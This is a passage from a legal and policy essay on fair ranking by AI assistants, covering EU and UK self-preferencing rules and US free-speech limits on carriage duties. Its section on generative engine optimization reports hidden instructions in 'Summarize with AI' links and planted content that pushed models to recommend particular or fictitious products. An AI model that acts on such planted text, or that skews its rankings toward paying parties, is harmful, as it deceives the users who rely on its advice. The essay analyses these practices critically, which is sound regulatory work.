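With disclosure, a label beside Hotel C would show the traveller that it pays a commission, but not that it would otherwise have been third. She would learn more from a button that re-sorted the hotels, ignoring commissions. An assistant that reads its answer aloud can't show a label or a button, and could only say that C had paid for its position.

Equal exposure creates a different problem by sometimes putting unsuitable options first. If the assistant rotated hotels A, B and C through first place, so that each got a third of the travellers, the average relevance of the first hotel would fall only from 0.82 to about 0.80. But if C were replaced by a hotel with a relevance of 0.20, perhaps because it is an hour outside Lyon, the average would fall to (0.82 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.61, and every third traveller would get a hotel that doesn't suit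 them. Rotation would also give owners a reason to list the same hotel under ten names to get ten turns. It makes sense for breaking near-ties, but not as a general rule, because travellers ask the assistant to find hotels that suit them.

### How American and European law drew the line

The outcome of the FTC's investigation of Google, which ended in 2013, depended on whether changes to search had helped users. Google had started showing its own shopping and travel results prominently and had changed its ranking in ways that pushed some rivals down. The commission concluded that these changes could plausibly count as improvements to the product, even if they harmed competitors. Google made only limited commitments, such as easing its restrictions on certain advertising tools and changing how it copied content from other sites, as Srinivasan recounts.

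The European Commission looked at similar conduct and reached the opposite conclusion. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its price-comparison service, Google Shopping. Google showed that service in a box with pictures at the top of the page and exempted it from the ranking algorithms that tended to demote rival comparison sites. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. The court said that whether a dominant company breaks the law by favouring its own product depends on the circumstances. In Google's case these included its dominance in search, how much traffic rivals got from it, and the fact that it both promoted its own service and demoted the others.

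The case took more than 13 years from the first investigation to the final judgment, and it is still having effects. In July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna's price-comparison business.

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act is meant to be quicker. A gatekeeper may not treat its own services more favourably in ranking than similar services from others, and must apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions". On July 23, 2026 the European Commission found that Google Search had broken this rule since March 2024. Its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) puts the self-preferencing fine at €460 million; the rest was for a separate breach involving Google's app store.

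#### The Commission's test for self-preferencing

The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers services from hotel and flight listings to translation and games. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the Commission's test. The test is met when Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service better than theirs.

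Most of the argument was about what counts as distinct. Google's hotel unit has a map, a calendar, a guest selector and a list of up to four offers. The Commission reasoned that a unit does more than a search engine if it lets people compare offers on the page with a view to booking. A unit can also be distinct because of where its contents come from. Google fills its sports panel mostly with data licensed from selected suppliers, so the panel is not the result of searching the web.

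Google replied that search results can take any form, including direct answers, and that the Commission needed evidence of what users thought they were using. The Commission accepted the first point, but it judged a unit's purpose by what the unit does and did not survey users. It also did not have to show that Google's conduct had harmed competition, which is the main practical difference from the Google Shopping case.

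Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own, or by removing that prominence from its own service. Either way, the Commission compares how Google displays the two kinds of service and avoids deciding which hotel best suits a traveller. This comparison resembles the "same criteria" rule applied to Google's own products. It also has the limitation that Wu noticed in net neutrality, because treating booking sites equally may leave less room for hotels' own websites.

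Businesses that had pressed for the decision welcomed it in a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), but said the central issue of how compliance would work in practice remained unresolved. Google began rolling out its changes in September and warned that they made search worse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that all the figures behind the warning came from Google. The warning could still be true, since some people will miss a map that let them compare hotels quickly. An independent test on a sample of European users would be easy enough to run.

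#### AI answers under Article 6(5)

The decision does not cover AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) or AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission is still discussing those proposals.

The Commission's reasoning fits some AI features better than others. AI Mode's hotel list, with its "Continue on Google" button for connected businesses, does much the same as the older hotel unit. A paragraph that summarises what several websites say about a hotel looks more like a search result in another form. According to Rijo, a Frankfurt court has interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly but has not decided whether AI summaries are part of the search engine. Article 6(5), like the rest of the Act, may not apply to ChatGPT.

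### Britain's fair-ranking rule

Britain has been more explicit about AI. On June 17, 2026, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a fair-ranking requirement on Google. The final text, in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, covers unpaid results shown to people in the UK, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also covers where Google places its AI features relative to ordinary results. Google has until December 17, 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's summary for businesses, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

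Google must use "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". In particular, it may not take into account whether a website's owner:

- advertises with Google
- has any other commercial or contractual arrangement with Google
- has kept its content out of Google's AI features, or out of Google services other than search
- has used its legal rights against Google

Google must also judge its own products by the same criteria as equivalent products from others. Together, these provisions come close to banning Google from giving weight to ownership or payment, and they also protect against retaliation. In the invented example, Hotel C's commission is a commercial arrangement, so it could not raise C's rank in the unpaid results.

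Several companies, including Skyscanner and Trainline, asked for a clearer definition of "objective", based on standards that outsiders could check. The CMA declined, saying in *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the ordinary meaning is clear enough. Grimmelmann would presumably disagree, but the rule does not depend heavily on the word because it lists specific forbidden considerations, and an inspector can test for each one.

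#### What the rule leaves out

The requirement doesn't apply to paid results or to how much of the page Google gives them, so Google could put Hotel C at the top in return for its commission, as long as that was a paid placement. Some companies told the CMA that paid and unpaid results were becoming hard to tell apart, and one blamed AI features in particular, but the CMA didn't change the scope. The distinction between paid and unpaid results will matter more in a written answer than on a page of links, because a single sentence can describe four hotels even if only one of them has paid.

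Google may also design a feature that contains only its own material. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give the example of Google's flights module, which Google must still place on the page by the same criteria as other results. Much of the rule might not apply to an AI answer built the same way. It is also unclear whether a hotel that AI Mode recommends by name, without a link, counts as a "search result". The rule does not cover the Gemini app, because the CMA left it out when it designated Google's search services.

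New features get a further exemption. For up to six months after launch, Google may depart from the rule on its own products if that is strictly necessary to find out how useful a feature is and where to rank it. The CMA can extend this period. Google had argued that it would have less reason to launch improvements in Britain without an exemption, while the group Movement for an Open Web feared that Google could use one to shut out rivals. The final version is fairly narrow, since it doesn't normally cover improvements to existing features and Google still can't favour advertisers during a test. But Google now changes its AI products so often that much of what British users see could be in a test period at any time.

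### Advertising and evidence of favouritism

Advertising in assistants is now common but not universal. Google has shown ads in AI Overviews since 2024. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on the free and Go plans, and promised that the ads would not influence answers. It has since announced ads for India too. Anthropic said in February that Claude would stay ad-free.

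Ads that appear below the answer, as OpenAI's do in India, are compatible with a neutral ranking if the company keeps its promise not to let ads influence answers. Outsiders could partly check this by asking the same travel questions from accounts that see ads and accounts that don't, and counting how often advertisers appear in the answers. All the accounts would have to use the same model, since people who pay more may also get a better one.

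Payment inside the answer is a greater danger. Hoppner and Uephues (2024), in *On the Antitrust Implications of Embedding Generative AI in Core Platform Services*, argue that dominant platforms often match customers with the business that earns the platform the highest margin instead of the most relevant one. They expect AI to make this worse, because users get one conclusion from the platform instead of comparing several sources. Both work for a law firm that advises clients on these issues, and they support the claim about margins more with reasoning than with measurements. But the incentive they describe is the same as in the hotel example, and a company could act on it with only a small change to a formula.

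There is still little public evidence that assistants favour their makers' own products or paying partners. Minici and colleagues' finding about OpenAI's media partners is suggestive but has innocent explanations. The Commission's case against Google is much stronger evidence of self-preferencing, but it concerns boxes on a search page, which anyone can photograph and measure. Showing the same for an assistant would require many repeated answers and probably the company's internal records.

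### Proving that a ranking was unfair

An assistant may rank hotels differently each time for reasons that have nothing to do with payment. Chen and colleagues measured such differences in an experiment with GPT-4o. They gave the model a question and a set of extracts from websites, recorded its ranking, then shuffled the extracts and asked again. Each option moved by an average of 2.3 places in rankings of well-known products, such as family cars, and 4.15 places in rankings of less familiar options, such as family law firms in Toronto.

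Chen and colleagues consider the effect on well-known products mild, but it could determine whether a hotel appears in a four-hotel answer. The effect came from changing the order of the extracts, without any payment or favouritism. When the researchers told the model to rely only on the extracts and ignore what it had learned in training, the average movement fell to 1.52 places for the well-known products and 0.46 for the others. So a company can reduce some of this arbitrariness.

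They also swapped the names of two options throughout the extracts, so each got the other's reviews. An inspector could use the same method to look for favouritism. If Hotel C stayed on top with Hotel A's reviews, something other than the reviews must be keeping it there. In the experiment, the swaps moved options by an average of 2.6 places among well-known products and 4.63 among the others, only slightly more than shuffling did. With that much random variation, an inspector who ran the test only once or twice would miss modest favouritism.

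Asking the same question more times helps an inspector detect whether commissions affect the ranking. Suppose an assistant puts Hotel C first in 40% of its answers when it has no information about commissions, and in 50% when it does. An inspector would need nearly 400 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Collecting them is manageable for one question about Lyon but much harder for thousands of questions in many languages, especially if the company changes its model halfway through.

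#### Personalisation

An assistant may rank hotels differently for two travellers because one is vegan and the other has a dog. These are good reasons, but they make it hard for a hotel to show that it was ranked lower unfairly, since it doesn't know what the assistant knew about either traveller. Test accounts with identical histories would remove the differences between travellers, but they would miss any favouritism that depends on a real history, such as sending big spenders to the hotels that pay the highest commissions.

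The better test is for the company to rerun a sample of real requests with information about payment and ownership removed, and compare the results. Only the company can do this, because only it has the requests. A regulator would have to make sure that the company protected users' privacy and did not choose a flattering sample. Under the CMA's *Fair Ranking CR Compliance Reporting Notice*, Google must describe any audits it has carried out, including their methods and results. The CMA could usefully ask for this audit every year.

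#### Trade secrets

Companies keep their ranking methods secret from competitors and from websites that would exploit them. The CMA's compromise resembles what Bracha and Pasquale wanted in 2008. Google must publish enough about its criteria for website owners to recognise possible discrimination. It must also give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that owners could prepare for, and at least 15 business days' notice of other significant changes it can explain. It may withhold information that would help people manipulate the results. It may also withhold commercial information if publishing it could significantly harm its business, but it must then tell the CMA what it left out and why.

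This division seems sensible, because hotels don't need the formula if someone they trust has checked it. But they then depend on the CMA's skill and persistence. An inspector who reads a description of a ranking system but can't run it may miss a commission hidden in the relevance score.

### Websites that write for assistants

Hotels can also influence an assistant without paying its maker. An industry called "generative engine optimization" has grown up to help them. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the technique as having two parts. Some text makes a page easier for the assistant's search to find, by matching the many ways people might phrase a question. Other text is meant to affect the answer once the model reads it, for instance by presenting a hotel as the experts' choice. These firms produce many versions of both, post them on sites that assistants often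 cite, such as Reddit, and then question the assistants repeatedly to see what worked.

Much of this is harmless. A hotel that states clearly how far it is from the station helps everyone. But Wen and colleagues also cite a Microsoft report about "Summarize with AI" links containing hidden instructions meant to make assistants recommend particular companies. In another case, from an OECD incident database, models in China allegedly recommended low-quality or fictitious products after someone planted material for them to find.

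It is hard to say how well such methods work in general. Wen and colleagues compare five academic studies. All five assumed that the assistant had already found the altered text, and only one used live assistants. The firms test their methods on live assistants, but they publish few details and have an interest in reporting success.

A rule against giving weight to payments would miss some manipulation. If Hotel C pays twenty bloggers for praise and the assistant repeats it, the traveller is misled even though the assistant's maker has received nothing and given no weight to any payment. A disclosure rule doesn't help much either, because the maker may not know about the bloggers. Wen and colleagues want assistants to disclose commercial influence on their answers and outsiders to test for it, but the law can more easily target whoever pays the bloggers. Consumer law in many countries already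 requires paid endorsements to be labelled.

The assistant's maker also has to demote manipulative sites. Grimmelmann's objection is most persuasive here, because a duty of equal treatment that made it risky to demote a dishonest site would make answers worse. But a company could also call a rival manipulative just to get rid of it. The CMA deals with this mainly through procedure. Site owners can ask Google to reconsider penalties its staff imposed manually, and should normally get a substantive reply within 14 business days. Owners whose sites Google manually removed from its index can use independent dispute settlement.

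An owner whose site falls because of an automatic change gets less protection. She can send Google feedback if the change distorts a market, but not if she has only lost her place to another site. Google has to report the feedback to the CMA once 50 different publishers have complained about the same change within 30 business days. To trigger a report, a hotel that dropped out of AI Mode's answers would need 49 other businesses to notice that they had dropped out too and complain about the same change.

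## Editorial freedom and free speech objections

A rule about how an AI assistant ranks hotels also limits what the assistant's maker may write, which raises a First Amendment issue in the United States. The First Amendment binds governments, not companies. A hotel that ChatGPT leaves out therefore has no constitutional claim against OpenAI, but OpenAI may have one against a law that requires it to include the hotel.

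The objection has four steps:

1. Choosing and arranging information, including other people's, is a form of speech.
2. An AI assistant chooses and arranges information when it answers.
3. A law that makes an assistant include a source, or rank it higher, therefore compels the assistant's maker to speak.
4. Compelled speech is presumptively unconstitutional, so courts will strike the law down unless the government can justify it.

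How much justification the government needs depends on the law's purpose. A law aimed at what people say is content-based, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to it. The government must then have a compelling reason and restrict speech as little as possible, a test few laws pass. A law with a purpose unrelated to the message, such as fair competition, is content-neutral and faces intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs a substantial reason and may not burden much more speech than necessary. Some laws, such as a speed limit that also slows newspaper vans, raise no free speech issue.

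### When selecting other people's words is speech

In 1972 the Miami Herald ran editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for the Florida legislature. A state law gave any candidate whom a newspaper attacked the right to a free printed reply. The paper refused to print Tornillo's, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. The justices had some sympathy with the complaint that a few media companies had gained too much power over public opinion, but they held that the government may not take over an editor's decisions about what goes into the paper. This is a problem for anyone who argues that assistants should have to include sources because a billion people use them, since under the reasoning in *Tornillo* influence alone doesn't justify making a publisher print something.

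*Hurley* (1995) extended this protection to people who write nothing themselves. Massachusetts courts had ordered the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay, lesbian and bisexual group that wanted to march behind its own banner. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order because the organisers of a parade express something by choosing who marches in it. They kept this right even though they had let in almost everyone else and had no single message. An assistant's maker could similarly argue that drawing on thousands of websites doesn't oblige it to include any other site.

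The main exception for a company that selects content is *Turner v. FCC*, which concerned a must-carry rule, a law requiring a distributor to transmit content it might otherwise refuse. The rule, passed by Congress in 1992, made cable companies give some of their channels to local broadcast stations. In 1994 the Supreme Court agreed that cable companies exercise editorial discretion when they choose channels. But it treated the law as content-neutral because Congress wanted to preserve free local television for households without cable, whatever the stations broadcast. The Court sent the case back for more evidence and upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four. By then the evidence showed that about 94.5% of cable systems had not had to drop any programming to comply.

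Other companies and institutions have lost because they weren't expressing anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools opposed to the military's policy on gay service members challenged a statute that cut federal funding to universities if they gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Court unanimously upheld the statute, reasoning that a school that hosts job interviews is helping its students find work and is not making a statement. For much the same reason, a shopping centre in *PruneYard* (1980) had to let people hand out leaflets.

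The outcome depends largely on whether carrying someone else's speech changes the company's own message. *FAIR* supports the case for imposing duties on phone makers and messaging apps, while *Tornillo* and *Hurley* support objections from companies whose assistants write the answers.

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) applied these precedents to the Texas and Florida laws against "censoring" social media users. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that Facebook and YouTube are speaking when they apply their content standards to their main feeds. Texas could not override their choices in order to produce what it considered a better balance of views. Kagan thought direct messages might be different, since a company that transmits them makes fewer editorial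 choices.

An assistant's answer seems to have a stronger claim to free speech protection than a social media feed. Facebook passes on posts as its users wrote them, whereas Gemini, when asked about a strike, reads several pages and writes a new paragraph.

### What *Moody* left open

Kagan's opinion dealt with feeds that follow written standards, such as Facebook's ban on hate speech. In a footnote she added that the Court did "not deal here with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to "independent content standards".

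Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, wrote separately about this gap. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find those posts, the algorithm merely implements their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also raised the case of a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful content and leave it to work out what is hateful. She asked, but did not answer, whether a "human being with First Amendment rights" has then chosen to reject any particular view.

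Judge Edward Davila (2026) answered part of this objection in August, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. California restricts personalised feeds for children whose parents have not consented, and Meta, Google and TikTok asked him to suspend the restriction. They argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly that the company thinks the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the companies don't decide what is interesting. Their systems predict how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch it to the end, and combine the predictions into a score. He called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He considered content moderation different because people write the rules and the rules express moral judgements.

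Some lawyers had expected rulings like this one. McBrien's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, read *Moody* as mainly protecting platforms when they enforce their own guidelines. The Harvard JOLT Digest, a law school publication, argues that state trial courts were right to let lawsuits over TikTok's algorithm proceed on similar grounds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that Barrett only raised a question, without full briefing, and that a few courts have treated it as an answer. The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Davila refused to suspend the law in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

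Techdirt has a point. A bookseller who recommends a novel because the customer enjoyed a similar one relies on a prediction about her taste, and most people would still call the recommendation an opinion. Davila's distinction would also divide a single reply from an assistant. When the assistant picks four hotels for a traveller who likes quiet streets, it acts much like what he called a mirror. When it describes the strike, it follows its maker's instructions on how to treat disputed subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents of such instructions, which resemble Facebook's standards. If other courts adopt his distinction, a law on how assistants rank hotels will be easier to defend than a law on how they report news.

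Even then, Davila's order would support only some duties. The California law limits the personal data a platform may use to build a child's feed. Davila upheld it partly because it doesn't require the platform to show anything in particular. That reason would not apply to a law that made Gemini include a newspaper.

### Whether an assistant's answer is anyone's speech

American courts faced a similar question about search engines and mostly sided with the companies. Search King, an Oklahoma firm, sold advertising on websites and priced it by the sites' PageRank, Google's score for a page's importance. When Google cut Search King's own score, the firm sued. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2003, holding that the score was an opinion that nobody could prove false. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), New York writers and video makers who promoted democracy in China complained that the Chinese search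 engine Baidu was hiding their work from American users. The judge compared Baidu to a newspaper editor and dismissed that case too. A Florida judge added in 2017, in *e-ventures v. Google*, that it didn't matter whether Google had removed a company's sites for profit or for a better reason.

These are trial-court decisions, which other courts need not follow. The judge in *Zhang* relied on the allegation that Baidu had deliberately favoured some political views over others, and he didn't claim to protect every search result. But the decisions are awkward for supporters of a non-discrimination duty, because all three plaintiffs complained of deliberate demotion, which the duty would forbid.

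Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk gave the theory behind such rulings in a 2012 paper for Google. They argued that engineers build their decisions about what users are likely to find useful into the algorithm, so search results express the company's judgement, much as a guidebook expresses its author's. Tim Wu disagreed in "Machine Speech" (2013). He observed that courts tend to protect products that carry someone's ideas, such as newspapers and video games, but not tools that mainly perform a task for the user, such as telephones and navigation devices. He thought a search engine was closer to a tool. An assistant can write an account of a strike, which resembles an article, and then book a room, which is a task. Wu's test would probably protect only the account.

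#### The developer, the user and nobody

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023) are inclined to think that the First Amendment covers what AI programs write. They accept that current programs have no rights of their own, so protection would come from the rights of the people who make the programs and, probably more importantly, the people who use them.

The developer's claim to editorial freedom is easiest to accept where someone made a deliberate choice. A company that instructs its model to present both sides of a labour dispute has an editorial policy, even though nobody there reads each answer. Some companies claim much more. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its Grok assistant is expressive and that Grok's outputs are protected speech (Stanger and Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*). The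 court may never rule on this, because Colorado had repealed its AI regulations by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Law professor Salib (2024) rejects the developer's claim, arguing that a model's answers don't communicate its developers' message because it can produce almost anything and they don't know what it will tell a given user. This argument is convincing for a sentence about a particular hotel, which nobody at Google had in mind, but less so for patterns that developers spent months training into the model.

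The user's claim avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the speaker having rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The readers had First Amendment rights even though the foreign governments that sent the propaganda did not. If a state forbade assistants to discuss strikes, the traveller could make the same objection.

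The right to receive information is a weaker argument against non-discrimination duties. A rule that makes an assistant include a newspaper in its answer harms the reader only if it crowds out something she wanted more. She also has an interest in advice that is not distorted by a hotel's commission. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court put listeners' rights ahead of broadcasters' when it upheld a rule requiring stations to give airtime to people they had attacked. The Court relied on the scarcity of radio frequencies, and it has since refused to apply that reasoning to cable television or the internet.

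Some of what an assistant writes reflects nobody's choice. If it invents a bedbug problem at a hotel, its maker didn't intend that claim. When Chen and colleagues changed rankings by shuffling extracts, no editor at OpenAI had decided on those changes. A law that made companies reduce such random variation would interfere very little with anyone's message. But a single ranking will usually reflect both accidents and judgements, and a hotel that falls to fifth place can't tell which was responsible.

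#### The *Garcia* ruling

The best-known decision on AI output came from a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida. He killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot from Character Technologies, and his mother sued the company. It asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 she refused. The company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", she wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model beneath an assistant.)

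Conway left open whether chatbots' words are speech, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights that qualifier. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, as the Florida public broadcaster WUFT (2025) reported. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

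Free speech advocates quickly criticised the ruling. FIRE, a civil liberties group, argued in a brief that it broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also called it a mistake. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that if AI output isn't speech, the government may decide what answers an assistant can give. Barthold has since joined NetChoice, the trade group that brought *Moody* and whose members include Google and Meta, but the danger is real. A governor could order assistants to drop reports of a scandal. But users' rights might be enough to prevent that without giving companies a broad right to rank hotels as they please.

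Later cases have not settled the matter. In September 2026 xAI lost its attempt to suspend a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images, but mainly because it had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in lawsuits over a suicide and a mass shooting. Megan Iorio of EPIC seems right that some of the things developers do to create chatbots are expressive, but that it is wrong to treat everything, or nothing, as speech (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, 2026).

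All these lawsuits concern harm that an AI system's words or images allegedly caused. None is about whether the government may require an assistant to mention a particular newspaper. A court could reasonably give speech more protection in that kind of case, because a judge can hold a company responsible for a dangerous product without deciding what the product ought to say.

### Testing three laws

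Even if courts come to treat an assistant's answers as its maker's speech, a non-discrimination duty might be constitutional, depending on what it requires the company to do.

#### A ban on exclusive defaults

A law that bars Google from paying a phone maker to carry only Gemini regulates a contract between two companies and does not change what any AI assistant says.

The best precedent is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), which concerned the news cooperative's by-laws restricting membership. The Associated Press argued that applying antitrust law to it violated the freedom of the press. Justice Hugo Black replied that the Constitution guarantees freedom to publish but not "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing". The court order opened membership without controlling what the Associated Press reported or what any newspaper printed. In *Tornillo* the Court pointed to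 that limit on the order when it struck down Florida's law.

*Turner* also supports a ban on exclusive deals, because the ban is meant to protect competition and works the same way whatever the assistants write. In *Moody*, the U.S. Supreme Court named enforcing competition law as a proper way to protect the public's access to many sources. If a court applied any scrutiny, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the ban should survive.

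A phone maker might answer that it chooses an assistant the way a bookshop chooses its stock. The ban would hardly affect that choice, because it would only stop the phone maker from selling Google a promise to exclude its rivals.

A duty to give rival assistants equal technical access, like the European one on Android, would take away a platform's freedom to refuse them. It would probably still be constitutional under *FAIR* and *PruneYard*, since letting another assistant use the microphone changes nothing that Google says. A duty on WhatsApp to carry messages to rival chatbots seems even more likely to be constitutional, given what Kagan wrote about direct messages.

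#### A ban on undisclosed payment for rank

Under the next law, an assistant may rank a hotel higher in return for a commission only if it tells the user. This does compel some speech, because the assistant must add a few words its maker might prefer to omit.

The Supreme Court allows the government to require a good deal of disclosure in advertising. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might have to pay court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Under the test from that case, the government may require a business to disclose plain facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The 15% commission that Hotel C pays is a plain fact, and the traveller who takes an advertisement for honest advice has been deceived. American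 law has long required broadcasters to say who paid for a programme, and in 2002 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission advised search engines to label paid results.

*Zauderer* applies to commercial speech, which should include a hotel recommendation that earns a commission but may not include an account of a strike based on reporting from a newspaper with a licensing deal. Justice Thomas also said in *Moody* that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*, because he doubts that compelled disclosures burden businesses' First Amendment interests so much less than restrictions on speech do.

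The burden depends on how much explanation the law demands. Florida's social media law required platforms to explain each decision to remove a post, and the Eleventh Circuit thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside on other grounds. An assistant's software could easily label each hotel that paid. Explaining to every hotel in Lyon why it was left out of each answer that omitted it would be a much heavier burden, and a law that required this would be at much greater risk of being struck down.

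Britain's fair-ranking rule requires more than disclosure. Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as other companies' services. An American version of that requirement would be harder to defend than a disclosure rule. Newspapers promote their own podcasts and events, and few people think the government could stop them. A legislature would have to rely on *Turner* and show that a dominant company was using its rankings to shut out competitors. The law would be more likely to be upheld if it covered booking and price-comparison services rather than news.

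#### A duty to include every news source

A law requiring assistants to include all news sources would almost certainly fail a First Amendment challenge. It would demand more than the Florida law struck down in *Tornillo*, which required the Miami Herald to print a reply only after it attacked a candidate. An assistant would have to include every news source in every answer about current events. Someone would also have to decide which websites count as news, which is a judgement about content.

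The duty's purpose would also be a problem. Supporters would presumably want readers to see a wider range of reporting. In *Moody*, the Court called that a fundamental aim of the First Amendment but held that government may not pursue it by changing what a private speaker says. Texas had tried to defend its law by citing *Turner*, but Justice Kagan answered that Congress in that case had been trying to save local broadcasting from a monopolist, not to improve the mix of views on cable.

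A careful legislature might copy Congress's approach to cable and present the law as a rescue of local newspapers, which lose readers when assistants summarise their reporting. That would be a more respectable purpose, but the cable law survived in court partly because each cable company controlled the only line into a home, and partly because nearly all of them had channels to spare. A user can open another assistant, and a two-hundred-word reply has no spare room. Adding a fifth newspaper means cutting something about the other four or making the user read more than she asked for.

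The law would burden speech less if the newspapers appeared in a separate list below the answer, because the answer's wording would stay the same. A court might still strike it down. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1986), California ordered an electricity company to put a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes, where the company had been sending its own newsletter. The state argued that the envelopes had room left over. The Supreme Court still ruled for the company, because the order forced it to help spread views it disagreed with.

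The three laws also differ in how much their constitutionality depends on the unsettled question of how far AI speech is protected. A ban on exclusive defaults is probably constitutional even if an assistant's answers are fully protected. A duty to include all news sources is probably unconstitutional unless courts decide that the answers have almost no protection. A disclosure rule is constitutional in most cases, but how far it can go depends on how courts classify the answers.

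Classifying AI assistants as common carriers would not by itself overcome these objections, because an assistant fits the definition of a carrier badly and a legislature can't take away a speaker's constitutional rights by calling it a carrier. Justice Thomas nevertheless wrote in *Moody* that lower courts should keep considering common-carrier status, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch also left room for the argument.

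### Claiming to be both editor and carrier

Supporters of regulation often reply that technology companies describe their role inconsistently. Google has told American courts for two decades that its search results are its own opinion. But when a Minnesota solar company sued over a false statement in an AI Overview, Google answered that the system had merely summarised the web. Stanger and Schneier collect several such examples and conclude that companies "cannot both be a conduit when sued and a speaker when regulated". A telephone company has to connect every caller in return for its immunity, while a newspaper can print what it likes but has to answer for libel. The maker of an AI assistant that got both the immunity and the editorial freedom would have neither obligation.

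At least one appeals court has refused to let a platform claim both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity for the same recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after copying a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. TikTok claimed immunity under Section 230. The Third Circuit reasoned that if *Moody v. NetChoice* makes a platform's recommendations its own speech, Section 230 can't cover them, because it protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech.

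The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify a carriage duty. If a company has both an editor's rights and a carrier's immunity, the obvious remedy is to remove the immunity. A newspaper that pays libel damages keeps its right to choose what it publishes. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, similarly describes AI output as probably having broad protection but remaining subject to defamation law. Stanger and Schneier want companies to be liable for what their systems produce, but don't ask Congress to make assistants carry anyone's content.

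American law has never made immunity conditional on neutrality. Congress passed Section 230 partly because a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for its users' posts because it moderated them. The law was meant to let services edit without that risk. Congress could offer immunity only to companies that accept equal-treatment duties for their assistants, but courts would probably ask whether it was using the offer to get companies to give up a constitutional right.

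The companies' inconsistency still matters as evidence. If Google tells one judge that its AI summaries only repeat what is on the web, another judge may reasonably doubt that the same summaries express Google's views.

### Pluralism as a reason for carriage in Europe

European law treats the state's role in free expression differently. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict expression where necessary in a democratic society, including to protect the rights of others. Since a 1993 case about Austria's broadcasting monopoly, the European Court of Human Rights has also regarded the state as the ultimate guarantor of pluralism in the media. In *Eker v. Turkey* (2017), it accepted an order requiring a local newspaper to publish a reply from a journalists' association the paper had criticised; under *Tornillo*, an American court would have had to strike that order down.

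France's Constitutional Council went further in 1984, when it held that having a variety of daily newspapers covering politics and general news is itself a constitutional objective. It reasoned that press freedom exists largely for readers, who need a real choice. The Indian telecom regulator similarly holds that free speech includes hearing a range of opinions. A law to widen the range of news that assistants offer would therefore at least have a legitimate purpose in France, but in the United States that purpose could lead courts to strike it down.

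European must-carry rules are explicitly justified by pluralism. EU countries may require cable and similar networks to carry specified radio and television channels if many people rely on those networks to receive them. The duties must be proportionate, transparent and tied to a clearly defined public interest. The EU's Court of Justice accepted pluralism as such an interest in a Belgian case in 2007. A year later, it allowed a German state to claim more than half the channels on a company's analogue cable network, as long as the economic consequences were not unreasonable. By contrast, the American cable law survived partly because evidence showed that it had displaced hardly any programmes.

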